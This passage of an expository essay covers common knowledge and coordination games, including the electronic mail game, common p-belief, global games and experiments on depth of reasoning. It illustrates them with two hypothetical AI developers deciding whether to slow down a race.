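Suppose that Alder and Birch's slowdown ends on a fixed date, that each developer must decide whether to take part as soon as it learns of the agreement, and that the payoffs build up evenly over the period. If Alder slows on signing and Birch slows when the notice arrives, Alder slows alone for some fraction f of the period. Alder's payoff is (1 − f) − 2f = 1 − 3f, which is better than the 0 from racing as long as f is below 1/3. With a delay of at most ten minutes, Alder does better by slowing whenever the slowdown lasts longer than half an hour. If it lasts 30 days, Alder gets at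 least 0.999. Birch also does best to slow, because it knows that Alder already has. The delay hardly matters for these developers, but it would matter for two AI agents whose whole interaction lasted a few minutes.

The result is very different if each developer can choose exactly when to start slowing. Suppose the notice is equally likely to take any time up to ten minutes, and Birch cannot tell how long it took. Slowing is worthwhile at any moment only if there is at least a 2/3 chance that the rival has already started. If Birch starts as soon as the notice arrives, Alder should wait 6 minutes 40 seconds after signing, since only then is there a 2/3 chance that Birch has the notice. But if Alder waits that long, Birch should wait 3 minutes 20 seconds after receiving the notice. Alder should then wait 10 minutes, Birch 6 minutes 40 seconds, and so on. No two waiting times suit both developers,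 so neither ever starts. If the maximum delay were one millisecond, each wait would be shorter, but still no pair would suit both.

In this version, a coarse model would give the wrong answer. The developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a start date and using a shared clock or, as before, by requiring each other to decide as soon as they learn of the agreement.

Fagin and colleagues also suggest requiring less coordination. For example, it may be enough for two generals to attack within an hour of each other. The matching state of knowledge has the same fixed-point definition as common knowledge, except that "everyone comes to know within the same interval of fixed length" replaces "everyone knows". The developers achieve this state as soon as Alder signs, with an interval of ten minutes. If Birch's notice could go missing, they could not achieve even this weaker state.

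The developers could also act as if they had common knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider this safe if nothing the agents will ever observe could conflict with it, and the computer scientist Gil Neiger developed the idea under the name "knowledge consistency". Alder could treat the agreement as common knowledge from the moment it signs. This would be false at first, but if Alder only gets weekly reports on what Birch is doing, it will never see evidence of that. If Alder could watch Birch's computers minute by minute, it might see them still running at full speed after the signing and would have to drop the assumption. Closer monitoring can therefore make the assumption harder to maintain.

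Gonczarowski and Moses redefine common knowledge in terms of what each player knows when a particular event happens to that player, rather than what everyone knows at one instant. In the example, the events are Alder's signing and the notice's arrival at Birch. As it signs, Alder knows that when the notice arrives, Birch will know that Alder knew of the agreement as it signed, and so on without end. The agreement is then common knowledge between Alder as it signs and Birch as it receives the notice. If knowledge does not change over time, the new definition agrees with the old one.

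The two events can be far apart in time. Gonczarowski and Moses give the example of a note sent by carrier pigeon, which takes seven to eight hours to arrive. But in every possible history, either both events must happen or neither, so the example fails if the pigeon might get lost.

They also show that the new definition can predict behaviour. Two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends a messenger, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Under the old definition, they don't have common knowledge of the good conditions until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, they have it when the first general sends the messenger and when the second receives the message, and it is an equilibrium for each to start preparing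 then.

This seems a good account of what people usually mean when they call an agreement common knowledge. But it does not help the developers who can choose exactly when to start. Although they have common knowledge of the agreement in the new sense, neither starts, because each needs to know whether the other has started yet.

### Small differences in how things look

*Uncommon Knowledge* argues that people don't have common knowledge even of something they are all looking at, with no messages involved. In its example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show and can see each other's faces. The hosts show them a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone loses $100, and both lose $100 if they press and the mast is not taller than 100 cm. The mast is obviously taller than 100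 cm, and this seems as public as anything could be.

But the same object can look slightly different to different people. Lederman supposes that people are only 80% accurate at telling which of two heights is greater when they differ by 3%. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did look 291 cm tall to her, for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps, the height is down to about 97 cm. Roman and Columba therefore lack mutual knowledge of order 37 that the mast looks taller than 100 cm to both of them, and one more step shows that they lack mutual knowledge of order 38 that it is taller than 100 cm. Alder and Birch would face the same problem if each used its own satellite images to estimate a data centre's power use.

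The argument does not require anyone to be unsure of what they themselves know. Alder, which could estimate its lead only to within a month, knew something without knowing that it knew it. Roman, by contrast, may know exactly how the mast looks to him and what he knows about it, but he doesn't know exactly how it looks to Columba.

Lederman has to assume that Roman and Columba commonly know that they are ideal reasoners and how much perceptions vary. In the story, the hosts announce these facts, so a defender of common knowledge who thinks that announcements create it can hardly object. Real people seldom have such information, so the argument does not prove that nobody ever has common knowledge, but Lederman thinks it casts doubt on the idea that people do. He extends it from height to shape, colour and sound. In the most extreme version, Roman looks slightly greyer and lumpier at each step,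 until the two do not even commonly know that he is not a rock. Since rocks know nothing, Roman and Columba have no common knowledge at all.

A direct reply to the argument is to deny that people are always ignorant of small differences in how things look to others. If Roman often knows that the mast does not look even slightly shorter to Columba, the chain of reasoning breaks. This reply seems strongest for AI agents, because two copies of a program that read the same digital file get exactly the same input, with no 3% variation. But each copy also has to know that the other has read the file and received it intact, which brings back the problems with messages.

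Thomason compares the argument to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time seems to show that a single grain is still a heap. Similar small steps would show that a mast that looks 300 cm tall to someone looks any other height to them too, which is absurd. However, Thomason also describes a version of the argument to which this comparison does not apply. Two people learn that they will each get a whole number greater than 1, and that the two numbers are consecutive. One gets 2 and the other gets 3. The person with 3 cannot rule out that the other has 4, someone with 4 could not rule out that the other has 5, and so on. They therefore have no common belief that both numbers are below a million.

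Thomason's main reply is that people form beliefs for a particular decision and leave out possibilities that do not seem worth considering. The two players might take it for granted that 10 is an upper limit. Such beliefs depend on what is at stake. Thomason normally believes that an accountant has received an email, but stops believing it and asks for an acknowledgement when a missed deadline would mean a large fine. This account is plausible for everyday coordination but less reassuring about rival developers, because it also predicts that common belief will disappear when a mistake would be very serious.

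The philosopher Dan Greco argues that successful explanations in the social sciences rely on common knowledge, so a theory of knowledge that rules it out is probably wrong. Lederman replies that experiments tend to disconfirm models that assume common knowledge, and that economists may favour these models because they are elegant. Explaining why Roman and Columba press their buttons doesn't require common knowledge either. Each only needs good reason to expect the other to press, and past experience can supply it, because people usually do their part when everyone can see that they would all gain. If Alder and Birch have never faced such a choice, each has less evidence about how the other will act.

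Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge in the usual sense but argue that they still have it in Lewis's sense, which concerns reasons to believe. Roman can have a good reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall without ruling out that it is 291 cm. Lederman's chain links possibilities that the players have not ruled out, but failing to rule out a possibility does not give a player a reason to believe it. The players' shared view of the stage can therefore give them reasons, at every order, to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Bozdag and Roy assume that it does, which seems reasonable here. Their argument defends the idea that the mast's height is public, but it does not defend models that require each player to have ruled out the alternatives.

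*Common Knowledge and its Limits* also defines common knowledge without an endless list of what each member knows about the others' knowledge. It says a group has common knowledge when its members share a single state of mind whose contents must be true, and that exchanges such as eye contact can create this shared state. This account might fit two chief executives in a room better than it fits two companies that follow each other through published documents.

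### The slightest doubt

A more general objection does not depend on assumptions about messages or perception. If Birch thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the notice of the agreement is a forgery, Birch has not ruled out a state with no agreement, so the agreement is not common knowledge. The same is true if Birch is sure of the agreement but has that tiny doubt about whether Alder is sure. Nobody is completely certain about such things, so on this argument nobody has common knowledge of them. The argument also covers AI agents with a shared memory, because memory can fail.

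In the models, an agent that knows a fact has ruled out every alternative, however unlikely. Knowledge in the everyday sense does not require such certainty. People know where they parked their cars, even though there is a small chance that someone has since stolen them. A modeller who wants Birch to know of the agreement in the models' sense therefore has to leave the forgery out of the table, and leaving out states can change a result, as it did in the six-world model of the generals.

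A doubt this small need not affect what the developers do. If Birch is otherwise sure that Alder will slow, a one-in-a-million chance of forgery leaves the probability that Alder will slow far above 2/3. Game theorists therefore often require only that each player give a fact a probability of at least p, which is the idea behind common p-belief. Lederman objects that their theorems about common p-belief still assume common certainty of other things, such as the payoffs and the players' rationality.

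## Does nearly common knowledge produce nearly the same behaviour?

Alder and Birch can safely ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a forged notice. Other small departures from common knowledge have much larger effects, at least in theory. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) described two players who would both gain by cooperating and who can have mutual knowledge of this to any finite order. However high the order, they never cooperate if their rationality is common knowledge.

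### The electronic mail game

Lederman discusses a variant of Rubinstein's game that uses the payoffs of the two-developer game. Suppose a third company may be about to overtake both Alder and Birch. If it is, a developer that slows gets −2 and a developer that races gets 0, whatever the other developer does. If it isn't, the payoffs are those of the two-developer game, so slowing can be the better choice. The two cases are equally likely, and only Alder finds out which one holds.

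If slowing can be worthwhile, Alder's computer automatically sends a message to Birch's. Whenever either computer receives a message, it sends one back to confirm. Each message has a 1/10 chance of failing to arrive, so the exchange stops sooner or later. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and chooses whether to slow or race. All of these rules are common knowledge.

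| Sent by Alder | Sent by Birch | Probability at the start | Mutual knowledge that slowing can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | None, since it can't |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | None, since only Alder knows |
| 1 | 1 | 0.045 | Order 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0405 | Order 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03645 | Order 3 |

The table continues in the same way forever, and no row gives common knowledge.

If Alder has sent nothing, it knows that slowing can't pay, so it races.

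If Birch has sent nothing, either slowing can't be beneficial or Alder's first message was lost. Using the first two rows, Birch assigns these cases probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11. Even if Birch were certain that Alder would slow in the second case, its expected payoff from slowing would be −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11, so Birch races.

If Alder has sent one message and heard nothing back, there is a 10/19 chance that the message never arrived and a 9/19 chance that Birch's confirmation was lost. In the first case, Birch has sent nothing, and Alder has already worked out that Birch then races. Even if Alder were certain that Birch would slow in the second case, the expected payoff from slowing would be −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19, so Alder races too.

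The same numbers apply to Birch when it has sent one message, to Alder when it has sent two, and so on. A developer always gives a 10/19 chance to its last message having failed, in which case the previous step showed that its rival races. By induction, both developers race after any number of confirmations.

If it were common knowledge that slowing can pay, the developers would be playing the original two-developer game, in which both can slow in equilibrium. In the mail game, racing is the only rationalisable action, and it makes no difference whether the developers have one order of mutual knowledge or seventeen. (Rubinstein's original payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which both players take the risky action whatever messages they get. Lederman's variant removes it.)

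Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real players would behave this way. So a modeller who assumes common knowledge because the developers have exchanged many assurances could be making a harmless simplification or a serious error, depending on whether the mail game accurately predicts how the developers would act.

### The importance of automatic, endless replies

More reliable messages don't help. Suppose only one message in a million fails. Alder and Birch will then almost always exchange a huge number of confirmations, but the exchange stops only when a message fails, so both know that one has failed. For each developer, the lost message is either its own last one or the rival's reply to it. Its own message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because the rival replies only if that message arrives. The chance that the rival is a step behind is therefore always just over 1/2,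 so the chance that the rival will slow down is below the 2/3 threshold.

The result also depends on that threshold. If a developer that slowed alone lost 0.5 instead of 2, it would need only a 1/3 chance that its rival slows in order to slow itself. Alder's probability of 9/19 would then be enough after a single message, and both could slow.

Rubinstein noticed that players can also coordinate if the exchange has a maximum length. Suppose Alder's computer sends one message and Birch's never replies. Alder is 90% sure that the message arrived. If Birch slows whenever it gets the message, Alder expects 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 from slowing. When Birch gets the message, it knows that Alder slows. These strategies form an equilibrium, in which both slow 90% of the time when slowing can benefit them.

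Now suppose Birch's computer sends one confirmation and the exchange then ends. If Alder gets no confirmation, the chance that its own message was lost is again 10/19, so Alder races. If Alder gets the confirmation, it slows. Birch is 9/10 sure that the confirmation arrived, so Birch slows too. Both now slow only 81% of the time. With a maximum of N messages, both developers slow only if all N arrive, which has probability 0.9 to the power N. For ten messages this is about 35%, and it falls towards zero as N grows. Each extra confirmation can add another order of mutual knowledge, but it makes the developers less likely to cooperate.

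People can usually choose whether to reply. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, studied a version in which messages are voluntary and costly, and found several equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages, while in another the informed player sends a single message and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. Lederman suggests on this basis that Rubinstein's result may apply only to rather special situations. Stephen Morris is less willing to dismiss the result. His *Faulty Communication* shows that it still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet at once. It may also hold when players decide strategically whether to communicate.

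*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) uses a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose a mediator sends Alder and Birch one message each when slowing can benefit them, and each message independently has a 1/10 chance of failing. A developer that gets its message is 9/10 sure the other got one too, so it is an equilibrium for each to slow on receiving it. This remains an equilibrium for any failure rate up to 1/3. The two developers then have only order 1 of mutual knowledge, since neither knows that the other has heard, yet they can cooperate where developers with seventeen orders could not. Counting orders is therefore a poor way to judge how close a situation is to common knowledge. Each developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow.

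### A developer that slows regardless

Lederman's answer, as for the two generals, is to give up common knowledge of rationality. The argument for racing assumes more about rationality at each step. When Birch has sent no messages, being rational is enough to make it race. When Alder has sent one message, the argument also requires Alder to be certain that Birch is rational. When Birch has sent one, Birch must be certain that Alder is rational and that Alder is certain Birch is. Each further message requires one more order of certainty, so the full result requires every order.

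To show how slowing can become rational, Lederman describes two possible types of each player. The labels here are new.

| Type | Belief about its rival | Slows once it has sent |
|---|---|---|
| Principled Alder | Certain that Birch is trusting | 1 message |
| Trusting Birch | 0.6 principled Alder, 0.4 cautious Alder | 1 message |
| Cautious Alder | 0.6 trusting Birch, 0.4 cautious Birch | 2 messages |
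| Cautious Birch | Certain that Alder is cautious | 2 messages |

Only principled Alder is irrational. After sending one message it slows, although it expects to get −11/19.

This makes slowing worthwhile for trusting Birch once it has sent one message. There is a 0.6 chance that Alder is principled and slows, and a 0.4 chance that Alder is cautious and slows only if it has sent two messages, which has probability 9/19. Alder therefore slows with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19, which is above 2/3, and trusting Birch's expected payoff from slowing is 7/19. After sending two messages, cautious Alder can make the same calculation about trusting Birch and also gets 7/19. Cautious Birch, after sending two, is certain that Alder has sent at least two and will slow.

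Suppose that both developers are in fact cautious. Both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, and they slow once each has sent two messages. The only irrational type is the principled one. Neither developer is principled or thinks the other is, but Alder thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Birch thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Alder is principled. As in the model of the generals, Lederman could extend this to any finite order of mutual certainty of rationality, here by adding types.

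These doubts can be remote, but at least one must be more than slight. Suppose instead it is common knowledge that each developer has the same chance r of being principled, whatever messages it gets. If a rational rival would race when it is a step behind, the rival slows with probability at most 10r/19 + 9/19. This reaches 2/3 only if r is at least 11/30, or about 37%. If r were 1%, two rational developers would both race, however many messages they got.

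Whether real developers would slow depends on what they actually believe about each other, and there the evidence comes from experiments on people.

### How many steps people take

People don't start out playing the mail game as Rubinstein's argument predicts. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) describes a version that Colin Camerer discussed in a 2003 review of experiments. Participants at first coordinated after receiving a certain number of messages. As they repeated the game, they needed more and more messages, until they could no longer coordinate. Inexperienced players behaved as if enough messages were as good as common knowledge, but with experience they moved towards the theoretical result. The early rounds are probably the better guide to how two developers would act if they faced such a choice only once.

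Strzalecki explains the early rounds by supposing that each player can take only a limited number of steps of reasoning and believes that others take fewer. Suppose the least sophisticated developers always slow. A developer that expects such a rival will slow as soon as it knows that slowing can be worthwhile. A more sophisticated developer may wait for another message, to be sure that its rival knows too. Strzalecki proves that if even very sophisticated developers expect mostly unsophisticated rivals, some finite number of messages is enough for all of them to coordinate. The result holds even if some developers have no limit on their reasoning, as long as there are not too many of them.

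*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) measured how many steps people take in reasoning about each other's rationality, using games in which the players form a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and their neighbour's. One player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does. The player whose payoff depends on that person's choice can find their own best action by assuming that the person is rational. The next player has to assume that their neighbour will make that assumption, and so on around the ring. Each participant made choices in eight such games. Kneeland classified 93% of them as rational, 71% as also believing that others are rational, 44% as also holding second-order beliefs about rationality, and 22% as holding at least third-order ones.

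If the same percentages applied to the mail game, the argument for racing would convince 71% of people in Alder's position after one message, 44% in Birch's position after one, and only 22% in Alder's position after two. The rest might race for other reasons, but a rival could no longer count on their doing so.

The percentages may not carry over to other games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect the order of rationality that an experiment finds, and they propose a new class of ring games to deal with this. It is also unclear why people stop reasoning where they do. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) point out in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* that researchers usually blame a limited ability to follow long chains of "I think that you think". People may instead be able to follow the chain further but doubt that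 others would. In that case, making the players cleverer would not by itself bring them closer to Rubinstein's prediction.

### A coffee before nine

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) replaces the messages with arrival times. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and neither knows who came first. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:50 doesn't know whether the other is in time. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are in time, but doesn't know whether the other knows this. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one order of mutual knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough to produce common knowledge.

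The researchers recruited 680 people online to play up to ten rounds, and 122 students to play up to thirty. The online players started with a $10 bonus and could lose up to $9.21 of it in a round if they went to different places. No agreed cut-off before 9:00 can prevent them from going to different places, because one player might arrive just before it and the other just after. The only safe plan is for both players always to go to the office, which would leave each with $9.80.

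Hardly anyone followed that plan. About 90% of people who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. The online players kept an average of $2.36. They did not settle on the safe plan with practice, unlike the players in Camerer's example, whose attempts to coordinate eventually broke down. Asked afterwards, fewer than 4% said that two colleagues could not safely agree to go to the canteen at any arrival time. And 89% said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have understood the term in its everyday sense.

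Bolander and colleagues conclude that people treat a few orders of mutual knowledge as if they were common knowledge. But many of the players' choices were sensible given what the others were doing. If a player arrived at 8:40, their colleague had arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. A colleague who arrived at 8:30 would almost certainly go to the canteen, and one who arrived at 8:50 would go about half the time. The colleague was therefore at least 70% likely to go to the canteen, which made it the better choice. The office was not a safe alternative, because a player who went there alone was also penalised. In the two-developer game, racing always gives a payoff of 0, so a nervous developer has a safe option that these players lacked. The experiment is good evidence that people don't reason through every order of knowledge, but weaker evidence that developers would risk relying on a rival.

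### Public announcements

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) compares public and private information in an experimental game where a risky action pays only if enough players take it. In one condition everyone saw the same information about the payoffs, and in the other each person got a private signal. In theory, common knowledge of the payoffs allows several equilibria, while private signals can leave only one, so behaviour should be harder to predict when the information is common.

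The researchers found only small differences. People moved somewhat towards the equilibrium that is better for everyone when they had common information, and stayed closer to the single equilibrium that the theory predicts when they had private signals. But it was about equally easy to predict when they would coordinate in both conditions. In *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, Kneeland (2016) argues that models with limited steps of reasoning predict this pattern, including the differences between public and private information, whereas standard equilibrium models incorrectly predict the effects of the two kinds of information.

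Psychologists have found a clearer effect of public announcements. In 2014 Thomas and colleagues studied people deciding whether to work together in a market. Some learned of the opportunity privately, some from private messages that also described what the other person knew, and some from a public announcement. Bolander and colleagues summarise this and similar work as showing that people chose differently after a public announcement than after private messages, but had trouble telling one finite order of knowledge from another. In related experiments with a Stag Hunt, which has the same structure as the two-developer game, participants were more willing to go after the large animal when a public smoke signal announced it than when they learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

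Lederman objects that none of this shows that common knowledge, in the technical sense, makes the difference. People may simply respond to public information. Hunters who see a public smoke signal need not know infinitely many things about each other's knowledge, or reason as if they did. Messages about what others know are also confusing. Lederman's *Common Knowledge* cites experiments in which people did roughly no better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes, which begin like "she thinks that he knows that she wants...". People might fail to coordinate on such messages because they can't follow them, or doubt that others can.

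*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) tested whether people connect the two notions. In the first study, participants read about two characters who either saw an event together, such as a car crash, or learned in private that the other knew of it. When the event was public, participants were on average 87.7% confident that the characters knew about it, and 72.5% confident in a statement with six levels of knowledge about knowledge. They were much less confident about such statements when the characters had learned of each other's knowledge in private. A second study used videos and asked about a statement with eighteen levels. When the event was public, 89.5% of participants agreed with a commentator who endorsed the statement, compared with 17.5% when each character had seen the event without knowing that the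 other had.

Most participants accepted that public information justifies very long chains of "everyone knows that everyone knows", which makes it harder to treat public information and common knowledge as unrelated in people's minds. This does not fully answer Lederman, because the participants judged what other people knew and did not have to coordinate with anyone. A public event might lead people to cooperate directly, and they might accept the long chains only when a researcher asks.

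## Which departures from common knowledge leave a prediction standing?

Counting orders of mutual knowledge is a poor guide to what Alder and Birch will do, so a modeller needs another way to tell whether a prediction holds without common knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed one that keeps every order but does not require certainty at any of them.

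### Common p-belief

A fact is common p-belief when everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is almost the same as common knowledge.

Common p-belief, like common knowledge, can be established without checking an endless list. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. Monderer and Samet proved that a fact is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

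Suppose slowing can be worthwhile only half the time, because a third company may be about to overtake both developers. A regulator publishes a notice whenever slowing can be worthwhile, and each developer has a 0.95 chance of seeing it, independently of the other. When both have seen it, each knows that it has seen the notice and assigns a probability of 0.95 to its rival having seen it too, so the event that both have seen it is 0.95-evident. Both are also certain that slowing can be worthwhile, so that fact is common 0.95-belief whenever both have seen the notice, which happens about 90% of the time when there is one.

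As with the mediator's messages, it is an equilibrium for each developer to slow if it has seen the notice and race otherwise. A developer that has seen it expects 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 from slowing, not far below the 1 that common knowledge would allow. A developer that hasn't seen one thinks there is a 20/21 chance that there was no notice. The developers don't have to see the notice at the same moment either. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that their new definition, which ties each player's knowledge to an event that happens to that player, also works for common p-belief.

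A chain of confirmations produces much weaker common belief. Suppose again that each message has a 1/10 chance of failing. Once Birch has received one message, it is common 9/19-belief that slowing can be worthwhile, because Alder believes with probability at least 9/19 that the message arrived. Further messages don't raise p above 9/19. For any higher p, Alder needs a reply before it believes with probability p that Birch has heard, Birch needs another message before it believes with probability p that Alder received the reply, and each further order of belief requires one more message. If each message fails with probability ε, the highest p is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is always below 1/2.

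In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) compare a chain of confirmations with a single message that nobody confirms. If one message in a million fails, the single message creates common 0.999999-belief when it arrives, while the chain never creates even common 1/2-belief. The two-developer game has an action threshold of 2/3, so only the single message can support coordinated action.

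*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that more information can reduce common p-belief. Suppose there is a 99% chance that slowing can be worthwhile, and neither developer can find out more. Then it is common 0.99-belief that slowing can be worthwhile, and both developers slowing is an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 each. Now suppose Alder learns the truth and starts a chain of confirmations in which one message in a thousand fails. If Birch hears nothing, it puts the chance that slowing can't be worthwhile at about 91%, and races. The argument from the mail game then applies, so both developers race however many messages arrive, and each one's expected payoff is 0.97 lower than it was without the extra information.

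Morris also warns against confusing common p-belief with an alternating chain, in which Alder is fairly sure that Birch is fairly sure that Alder is fairly sure, and so on. In one of Morris's examples, there are six equally likely states, and a fact holds in states 1, 2 and 3. Alder can tell apart the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and Birch can tell apart {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. In state 3, the alternating chain holds without end if "fairly sure" means at least 60%. But common 0.6-belief requires each player to be fairly sure about both players at once, and this fails at order 3 because order 2 holds only in state 3, to which Birch gives a probability of 1/3. Developers who have each checked only what the other thinks could therefore overestimate how close they are to common knowledge.

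### When common p-belief is enough

An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing only their own action. In the two-developer game, both slowing is a strict equilibrium, and so is both racing. Monderer and Samet's work implies that any strict equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions survives when the payoffs are common p-belief instead of common knowledge, provided p is close enough to 1.

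How close beliefs must be to common knowledge depends on the equilibrium. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced the p-dominant equilibrium, in which each player's action is best whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their equilibrium actions. In the two-developer game, slowing is 2/3-dominant and racing is 1/3-dominant. Suppose each developer slows whenever it assigns probability at least 2/3 to the payoffs being common 2/3-belief. Such a developer also assigns probability at least 2/3 to its rival slowing, so slowing is its best action. The same reasoning works for any p-dominant equilibrium.

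The theorem guarantees only that there is an equilibrium in which both slow. Both developers could also ignore the regulator's notice and race.

As Lederman objects, it also leaves other things as common knowledge, including the 0.95 chance of noticing and the developers' rationality. In this example, suppose it is common knowledge that a developer who notices has some chance of racing anyway, perhaps because its board is reckless. The other will still slow if that chance is below about 30%, since 0.95 × 0.7 is roughly 2/3.

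The restriction to finitely many actions matters. Morris and Shin describe two generals who want to meet somewhere along a street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end in wet weather. If they have common knowledge of the weather, they can meet at the better place. If they can stop anywhere along the street and have only common p-belief about the weather, in Morris and Shin's model they must always meet at the same spot, however close p is to 1. By analogy, two developers that mainly want to match each other's pace might be able to agree on a fixed speed but not on one that varies with the danger. A model that lets them choose only between slowing and racing would not show this.

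The developers don't need common p-belief if they can commit to their strategies in advance. Suppose that, before any messages are sent, Alder commits to slowing whenever slowing can be worthwhile, and Birch commits to slowing once it has received one message. If messages fail 1/10 of the time, Alder's expected payoff when slowing can be worthwhile is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and Birch's is 0.9. These commitments work even with an endless chain of confirmations. Without its commitment, Alder would reconsider when no reply came, and would race. Morris and Shin therefore expect coordination to be easier among computers that follow rules given to them than among agents that pursue their own interests.

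### Private estimates of the payoffs

Developers may also be unsure how much they would gain by slowing. A global game models this kind of uncertainty by giving each player a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993. Morris and Shin developed the theory in *Global Games* (2000) and applied it to bank runs and currency crises.

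Suppose a developer that slows receives t if its rival slows and t − 3 if its rival races, while a developer that races still receives 0. The original two-developer game has t = 1. Slowing is worthwhile for a developer that believes its rival will slow with probability at least 1 − t/3. If t is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 3, it is an equilibrium for both developers to slow, and it is also an equilibrium for both to race.

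Now suppose each developer has only its own estimate of t, which contains a small random error, and that all values of t seemed equally likely beforehand. A developer with an estimate below 0 expects to lose by slowing, whatever its rival does, so it races. If a developer's estimate is exactly 0, its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least a 1/2 chance that the rival races. The developer therefore expects at most 0 − 3/2 = −1.5 from slowing, and races too. Even with an estimate slightly above 0, it would do better to race.

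This raises the estimate below which both developers race, and the argument can start again from there. If both race below some estimate k, a developer with an estimate of k expects at most k − 1.5 from slowing, which is negative when k is below 1.5. Repeating the argument therefore rules out slowing at every estimate below 1.5. Slowing is always best above 3, and a similar argument works down from there to rule out racing at any estimate above 1.5.

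| Value of t | If t is common knowledge | If each has a very accurate private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Both race | Both race |
| Between 0 and 1.5 | Both race or both slow | Both race |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | Both race or both slow | Both slow |
| Above 3 | Both slow | Both slow |

At t = 1, both developers slowing is an equilibrium under common knowledge, but not once they have private estimates, however accurate. The model's result therefore depends on the assumption of common knowledge. Morris and Shin argue more generally that many models have several equilibria only because they make the simplifying assumptions that payoffs are common knowledge and that, in equilibrium, each player is certain what the others will do.

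The reason is the same as for the chain of confirmations. Whatever a developer's estimate is, its rival's is as likely to be lower as higher. For any p above 1/2, the developers therefore never have common p-belief that t is above any given number. They can still have many orders of confident belief. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and both estimates are exactly 1, both developers race even though each is at least 99% sure that t is above 0, at least 99% sure that both are at least 99% sure of this, and so on for thirty orders.

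Real developers may not follow such a long argument. Each step raises the cutoff estimate below which both developers race. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this cutoff rises from 0 to about 0.21, then to 0.37 and 0.51, and it passes 1 only at the ninth step. Each step requires another order of belief in rationality, and most participants in Kneeland's ring games showed fewer than three orders. Morris and Shin reply that players don't have to reason this way. A developer can use a rule of thumb instead. If it treats the rival as equally likely to slow or race and chooses the better action, it reaches the same answer.

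The action this rule picks is called risk-dominant. At t = 1, slowing against such a rival yields −0.5 on average, so racing is risk-dominant. Slowing becomes risk-dominant when t is above 1.5. A cautious developer might well use the rule, but one with good evidence about its rival would have no reason to.

### What a public estimate changes

Suppose both developers also see a public estimate of t, perhaps from an independent institute, and each combines it with its own estimate. If both kinds of estimate have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the public estimate is 1, then both slowing is again an equilibrium. Each developer knows that its rival has seen the same public figure, so it no longer has to treat the rival as equally likely to be more or less optimistic than itself.

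Private estimates have to be far more accurate than the public one to guarantee a single outcome. Under Morris and Shin's condition, if the public estimate in this game has a standard deviation of 0.1, the private ones need a standard deviation below about 0.012. The model therefore gets closer to the single outcome in the table as everyone's private information becomes more accurate, and closer to common knowledge as public information does.

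Even when there is a single outcome, a public estimate can affect it more than the estimate's accuracy would suggest. Suppose the private estimates are thirty times as accurate as the public one, with a standard deviation of about 0.0033. Each developer then gives the public figure almost no weight when estimating t. But if that figure is 1, developers slow only when their own estimates are above about 1.7, instead of 1.5, because each expects its rival's estimate to be slightly closer than its own to the discouraging public figure.

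Some evidence of this effect comes from outside the laboratory. Morris and Shin cite work by Michael Chwe on advertising during the Super Bowl, which reaches a huge audience whose members know that others are watching. Chwe found that advertisers who pay extra per viewer for large audiences tend to sell products that people want more if others buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh, rather than products like batteries. But Chwe had to judge which products belonged in which group. In the experiments by Heinemann and colleagues, common information made less difference than the theory predicts.

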